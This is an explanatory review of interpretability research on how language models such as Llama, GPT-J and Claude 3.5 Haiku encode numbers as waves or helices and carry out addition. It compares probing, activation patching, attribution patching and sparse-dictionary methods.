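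Suppose a model places the digits 0 to 9 around a circle at intervals of 36 degrees, so that digit d has the coordinates cos(36°d) and sin(36°d). Every digit has its own position, so no information is lost. The best estimate of the digit that a linear probe can make is

estimate = 4.5 − cos(36°d) − 3.08 sin(36°d)

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
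| Estimate | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The weighted sum flattens the circle onto a line, so digits from the circle's two sides land on the same point and the probe cannot distinguish 1 from 3, or 5 from 9. It still explains 63% of the variance because low digits get low estimates and high digits get high ones, so the circle looks like a noisy record of the digit.

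A classifier with a separate score for each digit can read the same circle perfectly, just as the output layer of the modular-addition network reads its circles. The classifier and the straight-line probe both use only weighted sums of the activation. The straight-line probe fails because it needs a single direction along which the digit steadily increases, and a circle has no such direction.

Larger numbers behave similarly. Three circles with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000 together identify every integer from 0 to 999. The period-1,000 circle gives the rough size, and the period-10 circle gives the last digit. The best linear fit from all six coordinates explains only 61% of the variance in the value, and nearly all of that comes from the period-1,000 circle. Real activations also have a linear component that tracks size, forming a helix-like shape, so a linear probe does somewhat better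 on them than on pure circles. But the last digit accounts for very little of the variance in a number's size, so a probe can miss it completely and still produce estimates that correlate well with the true values.

### Four probes and a thousand numbers

Kadlčík and colleagues worked with three families of open models: Llama 3 from Meta, Phi 4 from Microsoft and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI. All of them have a separate token for each integer from 0 to 999. The probes read the input embeddings, before any layer has processed them. Two of the probes estimate the value directly from the embedding x:

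linear: n ≈ a·x + b

log-linear: n ≈ exp(a·x + b) − 1

The other two choose among candidate integers. Each integer n has a fixed code sₙ, and the probe computes

score(n) = (W_out sₙ) · (W_in x)

Here W_in compresses the embedding to 100 dimensions and W_out converts the code to the same 100 dimensions, so the score measures how well the two agree. In the binary probe, the code is the number written in binary. In the sinusoidal probe, it is a list of sines and cosines of n at a fixed range of frequencies.

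The fixed codes let the sinusoidal probe recognise numbers left out of its training. The code for 42, for example, is known in advance, and the probe has learned from other numbers how codes relate to embeddings. An ordinary classifier has separate weights for each answer. Because a model has only one embedding for 42, holding it back for testing leaves the classifier with no example from which to learn the weights for 42.

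The researchers divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with probes trained on other numbers. An estimate from either of the first two probes counted as correct only if it rounded to the right integer. The other two probes chose among all the integers, including those they had been trained on. As a control, the researchers trained the probes on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, and accuracy fell to zero. This control matters because many models have embeddings with more than 1,000 dimensions, enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labels on its training numbers.

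The sinusoidal probe consistently did better than the other three. It has the same form as the binary probe and differs only in the code it uses for numbers, so its lead over the binary probe suggests that a flexible probe is not enough. The size of the code could also contribute to that lead, since the binary code has only ten bits and the sinusoidal code has many waves.

### Misread numbers and wrong sums

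To test whether the models rely on what the probe reads, Kadlčík and colleagues checked whether the numbers it misread were the ones that caused arithmetic errors. They asked the models to add pairs of numbers below 500 and subtract pairs below 1,000, then counted the errors in which the probe had misread at least one of the two numbers.

| Model | Addition: error rate | Share with a misread number | Subtraction: error rate | Share with a misread number |
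|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

The shares range from zero to about 41% and tend to be higher for models that the probe read less accurately. This pattern would appear even if misreading had no effect, because a probe that misreads more numbers overall will misread more of them in any set of sums, so the shares need a baseline for comparison.

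A chance rate can be calculated for Llama 3 1B, where the probe misread four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Only 4 can occur in the addition task, and it appears in 0.4% of the pairs. If the table is based on these four numbers, misread numbers appeared in addition errors more than ten times as often as chance would predict. In subtraction, 4, 977 and 999 appear in 0.6% of the pairs and 0.39% of the errors, so there is no sign of an effect.

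The researchers also tried to repair the four embeddings, keeping the probe fixed and adjusting the embeddings until it read them correctly. They then tested the model on sums in which one of the four numbers was an input or the answer. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplication. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the representation and saw the model's behaviour change. But most of the errors remained, and Kadlčík and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was very small. A comparison with equally large changes in other directions would make the result more convincing.

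The sinusoidal probe did badly on OLMo 2 32B, even though the model made errors in only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions. The model's number embeddings show little of the regular wave pattern found in the others. Someone relying on this probe would wrongly conclude that the model stores numbers imprecisely, the same mistake that linear probes had encouraged about the other models. OLMo 2 32B might encode numbers differently, or its layers might construct the waves after the embedding. Kadlčík and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the structure beforehand and does not apply to this model.

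### From embeddings to the other layers

Several of the same researchers extended the work to the rest of the network in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025). They trained separate probes for each layer and again tested them on numbers left out of training. The sinusoidal probe remained the most accurate. A single probe trained on every layer except one could usually read numbers from the omitted layer, with 95–100% accuracy for the middle layers of three models. It was less accurate on the first and last layers.

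They also tested numbers in ordinary text, including recipes, legal dates, medical codes and word problems, after replacing the original numbers with random ones so that each was equally common. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases and below 70% in only three. Probes trained on this text also worked on bare sums, but probes trained on bare sums worked poorly on the text. Training on natural language therefore helped here, even for reading arithmetic. The problem with the older probes was that they were designed to find numbers arranged along a straight line.

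A comparison with the tuned lens, a general-purpose method, bears more directly on whether such methods fail on numbers. The tuned lens is a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. Because long numbers consist of several tokens, Štefánik and colleagues tested how much Llama 3 1B's activations at one token retain about the tokens before it. With the tuned lens, they could detect ordinary words up to five positions later, but numbers no more than two positions later and with at most 50% accuracy. The natural interpretation would be that the model loses information about numbers sooner than about words.

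A version of the sinusoidal probe that learns its own frequencies contradicted this. At the last token of a number, it recovered the token just before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero five tokens back. So the tuned lens had missed a large amount of numerical information. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers built the sinusoidal probe specifically for numbers, while the tuned lens has to work for every token.

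The results for the models' answers are harder to interpret. When Štefánik and colleagues analysed Llama 3.2 3B, a probe in at least one layer found the right result for 26% of the multiplications and 94% of the divisions that the model got wrong. Counting a success in any layer gives the probes many chances to be right, and a trained probe may do some of the calculation itself. The researchers then mixed an artificial activation, which the probe read as the right answer, into the model's own activations whenever the model was about to make an error. With the best layer and mixing ratio, this corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The experiment indicates that later layers can use numbers in this format, but it doesn't show that the model had already worked out the answer, because the researchers supplied it.

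The new probe also fails on the first item in a list. When the researchers tested it on the days of the week and the months, holding out one item each time, it missed only Monday and January in every model. When they reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead, so the error came from how the probe treats position zero, not from the model. The older probe had misread the number 0 in Llama 3 1B, but the partial success of the repair suggests that not all of the older probe's misreadings were artefacts.

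### When the waves are there but the digit is not readable

If models store numbers as waves, a researcher can look for the waves without a probe, by applying a Fourier transform to the embeddings of 0 to 999 and seeing which periods stand out. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model it examined, including word embeddings that predate transformers. The same peaks appear without a model, in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. People write round numbers more often than others, so even these counts have a period of 10.

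The peaks therefore do not guarantee that a classifier can read the last digit. Fu and colleagues prove this with a construction that places every number on a line at

position(n) = 5 × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

For 347, the second term is B × 34. With B = 0.03, the numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 0 get values from 0 to 2.97, those that end in 1 get values from 5 to 7.97, and so on, so a linear classifier can separate all ten groups. With B = 31, the numbers that end in 0 get values from 0 to 3,069, and those that end in 1 get values from 5 to 3,074. The groups overlap almost entirely, so the classifier does little better than guessing.

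The period-10 wave and its harmonics have the same power in both cases, because that power depends only on the distances between the averages of the ten groups, and neighbouring averages are always 5 apart. The classifier also needs each group to be compact compared with those distances. The researchers prove that separating the groups linearly requires some power at the period, but that no amount of power guarantees it.

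The same thing happened in networks they trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. They scored linear classifiers on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Classifiers for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer, 78 on a recent recurrent network, and no better than chance on an LSTM, an older recurrent design. The LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's, but variation among numbers with the same last digit obscured it. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward to the next, raised the LSTM's score to 39.

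Changing the training text had a similar effect. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in it with a random one, while keeping each number as common as before. The transformer still had the peaks, but the accuracy of its classifiers fell to chance. The readable version of the digit must therefore come from the contexts in which numbers appear. It also seems useful, since the transformer trained on the original text later learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on random numbers.

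Fu and colleagues warn that earlier researchers, including Nanda and colleagues in their work on modular addition, inferred too much from Fourier peaks. The warning is sound when a spectrum is the only evidence, but Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies and measured how much worse the model performed.

Training on arithmetic alone can also produce readable digits, depending on how the sums are split into tokens. In nine-digit addition, each number takes up to three tokens, and the model has to compute each token of the answer modulo 1,000. In three-digit addition with answers up to 999, each number fits in one token, so the model doesn't need to use remainders. Fu and colleagues projected the embeddings onto a circle and assigned each number to the nearest of ten evenly spaced directions. This circular probe identified the last digit with 84% accuracy after nine-digit training and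 11% after three-digit training, compared with 10% for guessing. Ordinary linear classifiers, which can use more than two dimensions, read the last digit almost perfectly after nine-digit training. The model trained on three-digit addition also had no peaks at the relevant periods, so the comparison shows a difference in what training produces, and the LSTM remains the clearer case of periodic patterns without readable digits.

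They did so in larger pretrained models too, with scores above 99 for the last digit in all eight that Fu and colleagues tested. The largest was DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, so size alone is unlikely to explain why OLMo 2 32B is different. For remainders on division by 7, DeepSeek-V3 scored 84, but the other seven models, including Llama 3 8B, were close to chance. Yet the sinusoidal probe can recover nearly every number from the embeddings of the Llama 3 models, and a number determines its remainder. This is probably because these embeddings have strong waves at periods of 2, 5 and 10 but not at 7, so the remainder is available only to a probe that first computes the number.

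## Addition in language models: one algorithm or many rules of thumb

A probe that reads 36 and 59 from a model's embeddings does not show how the model adds them to get 95. Two research groups traced this computation with standard methods, mainly activation patching, and reached apparently opposite conclusions. One found the clock algorithm already known from small modular-addition networks, while the other found a large collection of rules of thumb that each handle part of the problem, with no single algorithm behind them. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results.

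### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations after the first layer showed strong waves at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The activations also had a component that grew roughly in proportion to the number. The researchers therefore modelled the activation for a number a as

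helix(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

B(a) has nine entries, and the matrix C, which they fitted by linear regression, gives each entry a direction in activation space. With only one period this would be an ordinary helix, because the point circles around as it moves along a line. Here four circles share one line. (One of the nine entries does nothing, since sin(πa) is zero for every whole number.)

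To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table gives the rise at the best layer for the helix and three alternatives: the complete activation, its nine principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) and a polynomial with nine terms.

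| Task | Complete activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

The helix contains most of the information the model needs for addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so having nine adjustable directions does not by itself explain the result. The helix did worse than the principal components on multiplication and division, which suggests that these tasks use other numerical structure in the activations.

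### From two helices to a third

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by rotation. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into helix(a+b), and those in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. For 36 + 59, the angles on the four circles are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total, less full turns | 95 |
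|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° |

All four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 have identical angles, and only the straight part of the helix distinguishes them.

The main evidence is a patching test at the last token. The researchers replaced the whole activation there with a fitted helix(a+b), which has nine parameters for each activation dimension. At some layers, this restored the right answer better than patching in the first 27 principal components of the real activation. The information that determines the answer must therefore occupy a small part of the activation and depend on the sum in roughly the way the formula describes. However, the comparison slightly favors the helix because it is fitted using the known sum, while principal components capture the directions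 of greatest variance, whether or not they affect the answer.

This evidence also concerns the result of the computation, and a model could place 95 on a helix however it had arrived at 95. In the modular-addition networks, for example, both the clock and the pizza algorithm put their answers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore examined individual neurons. They used attribution patching to select 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total. GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts when every other neuron was fixed at its average. They then modelled the input to each selected neuron as a sum of straight lines and waves in a, b and a+b. Replacing the real inputs with these fits kept about 75% of the performance. The fits relied mostly on a and b in the earlier MLPs and on a+b in the later ones, as the proposed sequence predicts.

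Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities to build helix(a+b), but they could not isolate that computation. The evidence for a clock is therefore weaker than the evidence for the helix. The fitted helix(a+b) had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models, which they attribute to Llama's gated MLPs, where each neuron multiplies two values computed from the input. Models such as Gemma 2 9B, which split numbers into single digits, must need further steps to combine the digits.

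### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, began with the components instead of the representation. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find a circuit for each of the four basic operations. Together with the MLPs, six attention heads were enough for addition and 20 for multiplication. The circuits had an average faithfulness of 0.96, measured against a model with all components fixed at their averages. A linear probe could read the answer only at the last token and from layer 16 onwards, so they looked for the arithmetic in the MLPs there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

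Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands. One neuron was active in subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and its output raised the scores of those same answers. Others responded when a number was even, or had a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or when the two operands were equal. A prompt such as 226 − 68 satisfies many such rules. Each matching neuron adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

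To count the rules, they wrote a program that assigns them to neurons. If k prompts satisfy a rule, the program takes the k prompts to which a neuron contributes most and assigns the rule to that neuron when at least 60% of those prompts satisfy it. It assigned at least one rule to 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation.

Two ablation experiments tested whether these neurons matter. Silencing all the neurons of one rule reduced accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced accuracy less on other prompts. In the second experiment, silencing neurons from all the rules that applied to a prompt reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 neurons per layer from the rules that applied was enough to bring accuracy close to zero at every stage of training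 the researchers examined. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate, algorithm-based mechanism is unlikely.

Prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics on average than prompts it got right, so missing heuristics do not explain its errors. However, those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support on the prompts it got wrong. Nikankin and colleagues contrast such errors with the reliability of a true algorithm, but a clock algorithm with noisy angles would also make mistakes, so imperfect accuracy is weak evidence that the model doesn't use an algorithm.

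### The graph for 36 + 59

Unlike these two groups, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse dictionary in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in the company's online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They replaced the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder and drew an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which latents are active on one prompt and how they contribute to each other and to the answer.

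The graph for "calc: 36+59=" had two main paths. On the first, latents for approximate numbers led to one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", and then to "the sum is near 92". On the second, latents for the final digits led to one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and then to "the sum ends in 5". The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

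*Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, tested the two paths by intervention. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 disabled the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as one would expect if both final digits had been 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the pattern does not hold exactly.

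The same paper explains why there has to be a latent for the pair of digits. Before its threshold, a latent's activation is a contribution from a plus a contribution from b, so for any four numbers

f(x, y) + f(z, w) = f(x, w) + f(z, y)

Suppose a latent were active for every sum equal to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The left-hand side would be positive, so at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 would also activate it. A latent that reads only a and b therefore cannot detect a sum in one step. It can detect a particular pair of endings, and later latents can combine all the pairs that give the same result. Ordinary ReLU neurons that read a and b separately have the same limitation, whether their inputs are digits or waves.

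This is a success for a sparse method on arithmetic. The transcoder separated two paths that the researchers could manipulate independently, although it was not designed to look for digits or remainders. The latent for endings in 6 and 9 was also active in text that was not written as a sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal began. When the Anthropic researchers replaced it with the latent for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. It was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45.

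But the graph does not contain a helix. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, report on the interpretability website Neuronpedia that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP's output, which it can do without keeping the circle in one piece. The result is a lookup table like the one that an SAE's tiling of circles implied for modular addition. The researchers add that an attribution graph traces one execution, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but a general method for x + y only becomes visible across many prompts.

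### A rule can be a slice of a wave

The helix and the heuristics conflict less than their authors' conclusions suggest, because a neuron that reads waves can behave exactly like a rule. Suppose that a model has already built helix(a+b), and that a neuron adds up three waves, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, that all peak when the sum ends in 5. Its input depends on how far the last digit is from 5:

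| Distance from 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the waves | 3 | 0.12 | 0.5 | −2.12 | 0.5 | −1 |

If the neuron subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, it outputs 2 when the sum ends in 5, and 0 otherwise. A plot of this neuron would show a perfect last-digit rule, even though all its inputs are periodic.

The program that Nikankin and colleagues used would assign a rule even to a much less rule-like neuron. For example, a neuron that outputs only the positive half of a single period-10 wave, peaking at sums ending in 5, is 81% as active for sums ending in 4 or 6. Yet if k prompts have sums ending in 5, they are the k prompts that activate the neuron most, so the overlap is 100%. The program could similarly mistake the peak of a slow wave for a range. The 91% is therefore compatible with both accounts. So are the ablations, because a clock would also fail without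 the neurons that most support the right answer.

McCracken and colleagues prove that, in their idealised modular-addition networks, a wave-shaped neuron with a threshold is active on a group of numbers that includes the right answer, much as a rule would be. There is also some direct evidence that neurons of this kind work as parts of a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studies a full-sized Llama model answering questions such as what time it will be four hours after 18:00, and groups the neurons involved by the period of their activation. Six of them have a period of 5, and their outputs add up to a vector whose angle roughly matches the right answer modulo 5. Someone who described these neurons one at a time would have six remainder rules and might not notice the vector.

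*Circuit Tracing* found that some of the latents important for addition resembled sums of waves with a threshold, while others responded to numbers beginning with particular digits, such as 9_ or 95_. According to the paper, Fourier terms cannot describe these digit-based latents. Most likely, these models store numbers largely as waves, many of the "rules" are slices of those waves, and some rules based on written digits work alongside them.

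Researchers would have to apply both accounts to the same neurons to settle how much each explains. GPT-J is the obvious choice because both groups have studied it. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced neurons' inputs with fitted waves and kept about 75% of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues silenced neurons, which shows that the neurons matter but does not test whether the rules assigned to them are right. A test of the rules would replace each neuron with its rule, fully active where the rule applies and silent elsewhere, and compare this version with the fitted waves on sums left out of the fitting.

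A second experiment would remove the helix from the activations that feed into these neurons. If a neuron still followed its rule, it must be getting the information from somewhere else. It would also help to examine the shape of the neuron's input before the nonlinearity. A detector that is fully on for one last digit and off for the other nine contains waves with periods of 3⅓ and 2.5 that are as strong as those with periods of 10 and 5. The fitted helix lacks the waves with periods of 3⅓ and 2.5, so finding them in the input would mean that an earlier layer had already produced something sharper than the helix.

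The evidence for rules of thumb is stronger for longer numbers. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, 2025) found that when models add several numbers, they detect a carry from the next digit position only, however they split numbers into tokens. This shortcut can fail even with two numbers. In 445 + 555, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether the hundreds receive a carry depends on the units, two places away. A helix for single-token numbers doesn't show how a model passes carries between tokens, so models could use the clock algorithm for short sums and a heuristic for long ones.

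### The same sums in words and in code

Nearly all of this evidence comes from bare sums. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B use the same neurons when a problem is written in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. For each format they ranked neurons by attribution patching and rechecked the top candidates with activation patching. They kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

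The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as the researchers included lower-ranked ones. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved nearly all performance once they allowed 100 to 500 candidates per layer. Multiplication and division needed more candidates. The researchers left the attention heads and earlier layers untouched, so the result applies only to the last part of the computation.

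When Llama 3 8B solved a problem as code or as a word problem but failed on the same problem in symbols, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the state of that circuit. The result shows that the model can use activations from the other formats when it solves a problem in symbols. But these neurons sit late in the network and directly promote the answer, so copying their activations may just supply the right answer. The original fault could lie in an earlier step specific to the format, such as reading the operands.

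The functions of the shared neurons carried over less completely. For addition in Llama 3 8B, 53.9% of the labelled neurons received exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, compared with 5.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For the other operations, the share was between 20% and 25%. Exact agreement is a strict standard because a neuron can have several labels, and partial overlap was considerably higher. These figures show that the neurons respond to similar numbers in each format. They don't show whether the model uses waves or rules, because a slice of a wave can also receive a rule label.

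In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made the change of form much harder by writing the numbers as words, as in "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". They gave 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 2,000 additions and subtractions in numerals, English, Spanish and Italian. For each model and format, they defined the circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. The table shows the median accuracy, the average overlap with the numeric circuit (neurons in both circuits divided by neurons in either) and the correlation across models between overlap and accuracy.

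| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 |

An overlap of 0.145 means the two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, compared with 1% for random sets of this size. The Italian correlation is not statistically significant, and even the English one is imprecise because it is based on only 13 models.

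The same pattern held on individual problems. De Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the numeric circuit's neurons on each problem, and correct answers tended to have higher totals. The median correlation between the total and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. The answer was almost always wrong when the numeric circuit contributed little, and a large contribution made a correct answer more likely but did not guarantee it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the total predicted errors at least as well as probes trained to predict correctness. The model's uncertainty about the next token predicted errors about as well as the total did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian.

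De Varda and colleagues' overlaps look much lower than those of Naganna and colleagues, but the two experiments selected problems differently. Naganna and colleagues identified the circuit for each format using only problems that the model had solved in that format. De Varda and colleagues included failures, so in Italian they were mostly measuring the neurons behind wrong answers. The low overlap could then be either a cause or a result of failure, although their activation patching confirmed that the numeric circuit has more causal influence on problems the model gets right. They also point out that overlap does not establish which procedure the shared neurons carry out. An explanation based on problems written in numerals may therefore hold for word problems that the model solves, but it is a poor guide to what happens when the model fails.

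## Gradient and masking methods on functions that change sharply

Several of the arithmetic studies, including those by Kantamneni and Tegmark and by Naganna and colleagues, used attribution patching to choose which neurons to examine. Attribution patching estimates are reliable only if the model's output changes smoothly with the activations. Other methods hide parts of the input and assume that the parts interact in small groups. These assumptions are explicit mathematical statements, so we can calculate what happens when a function violates them.

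### Attribution patching as a straight-line estimate

Activation patching changes an activation from a to a + δ and measures the change in a score M, such as the log-probability of the right token. Taylor's theorem splits that change into three parts:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ·∇M + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The gradient ∇M is the slope of the score at a, and the matrix H of second derivatives describes how that slope changes nearby. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, the activation change times the gradient. The method takes little compute because a single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every component.

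A sine wave shows when the estimate becomes inaccurate. For M(x) = sin(ωx), the slope at 0 is ω. If x moves from 0 to Δ, the estimated change is therefore ωΔ, while the true change is sin(ωΔ).

| ωΔ | Estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0998 |
| π/2 | 1.57 | 1 |
| π | 3.14 | 0 |

The estimate is almost perfect when the move covers a small part of a cycle, but when it covers half a cycle, the estimated effect is large and the true effect is zero. The error depends only on ωΔ, the wave's frequency times the length of the move, so a long move on a slow wave can cause the same error as a short move on a fast one.

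A jagged task doesn't necessarily make attribution patching inaccurate, because ω in this calculation measures how fast the score varies with the activation, which can be very different from how fast it varies with the text. In the earlier example of the clock algorithm with p = 7, the k = 1 circle gives the answer 2 a score of 1 for 3 + 6. Changing the 3 to a 4 lowers that score to 0.623, a true effect of −0.377. As a function of the number a, the score is a cosine at its peak, where the slope is zero, so a gradient with respect to a predicts no effect. But the network stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), and for a fixed b the score is a weighted sum of those two values. A gradient with respect to them therefore predicts −0.377 exactly, and would be exact for any other replacement number. Real networks add some curvature in their MLPs and in the final conversion to probabilities, so the prediction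 is no longer exact.

### Integrated gradients and second-order corrections

Integrated gradients (2017) averages the gradient at several points between a and a + δ. With enough points the result is exact, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change in the function. For the sine wave with ωΔ = π/2, two evenly spaced points give 1.026 and five give 1.004, compared with the true value of 1.

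Applying integrated gradients to each component separately takes a forward and a backward pass per point. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate that ten points for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Activation patching needs only one forward pass per head and gives the exact effect, so integrated gradients used this way takes more compute than the method it is supposed to approximate. A faster version moves all the components together and needs only ten passes in total, but it measures each component's contribution while the others are also changing, which is different from the effect of patching that component alone.

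Zhang and Wang propose adding the second term of the Taylor expansion instead. They can compute this term, ½ δᵀHδ, without constructing the whole matrix H, using about three times the computation of a single backward pass. The correction would not change the estimate for the sine wave in the table, because a sine has no curvature at 0. Dividing the move into steps and correcting each one does work. With ωΔ = π, where the original estimate was 3.14 and the true value is 0, two steps give 0.34 and five give 0.02.

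They prove that the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps if the curvature does not change too abruptly along the path. To check this condition, they used three points on each path to estimate how fast the curvature changes. The resulting error bound held for 82% of the head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma 2 2B. The violations in GPT-2 were concentrated in the first layer.

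### Errors on names, facts and years

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with activation patching on three tasks. In the first, the model has to supply the right name, much as in Cunningham and colleagues' test with Alice and Bob. The second is factual recall. In the third, called Greater-Than, the model reads that a war lasted from, say, 1741 to 17__ and should complete the year with a number above 41. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The second number in each cell is the error after a five-step correction.

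| Model | Names | Factual recall | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1 → 3.0 | – | 44.1 → 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 → 18.0 | 68.7 → 64.4 | 35.7 → 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.8 → 2.9 | 41.6 → 32.1 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 → 6.6 | 51.7 → 40.7 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 → 3.5 | 53.2 → 48.7 | 19.5 → 6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | 60.8 → 56.9 | – |

Errors were largest on factual recall in every model tested on it, and the correction helped least there. The two models with results for both factual recall and Greater-Than had much smaller errors on Greater-Than. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, errors were smaller on the name task than on Greater-Than, but that comparison is less fair because Zhang and Wang swapped the names in the name task and replaced a token with a random one in the other two tasks.

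Greater-Than is the only numerical task of the three, and it is a weak test of the hypothesis because its correct answers change slowly. Moving the first year from 1741 to 1742 removes just one of the 58 acceptable continuations, whereas changing any one input to an addition problem changes the answer. The test is also weak because the random token replaced a word near the start of the sentence, which apparently left the year unchanged.

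The errors can be large enough to hide an important component. In GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated names ranked 7th of 144 by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The one-step correction moved the head up to 12th. Naganna and colleagues rechecked their top candidates with activation patching, which removes false positives but can't recover a neuron left out of the first ranking's top candidates.

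Zhang and Wang find such cases in advance by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. Flagging every component in Pythia-410M with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those with errors over 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

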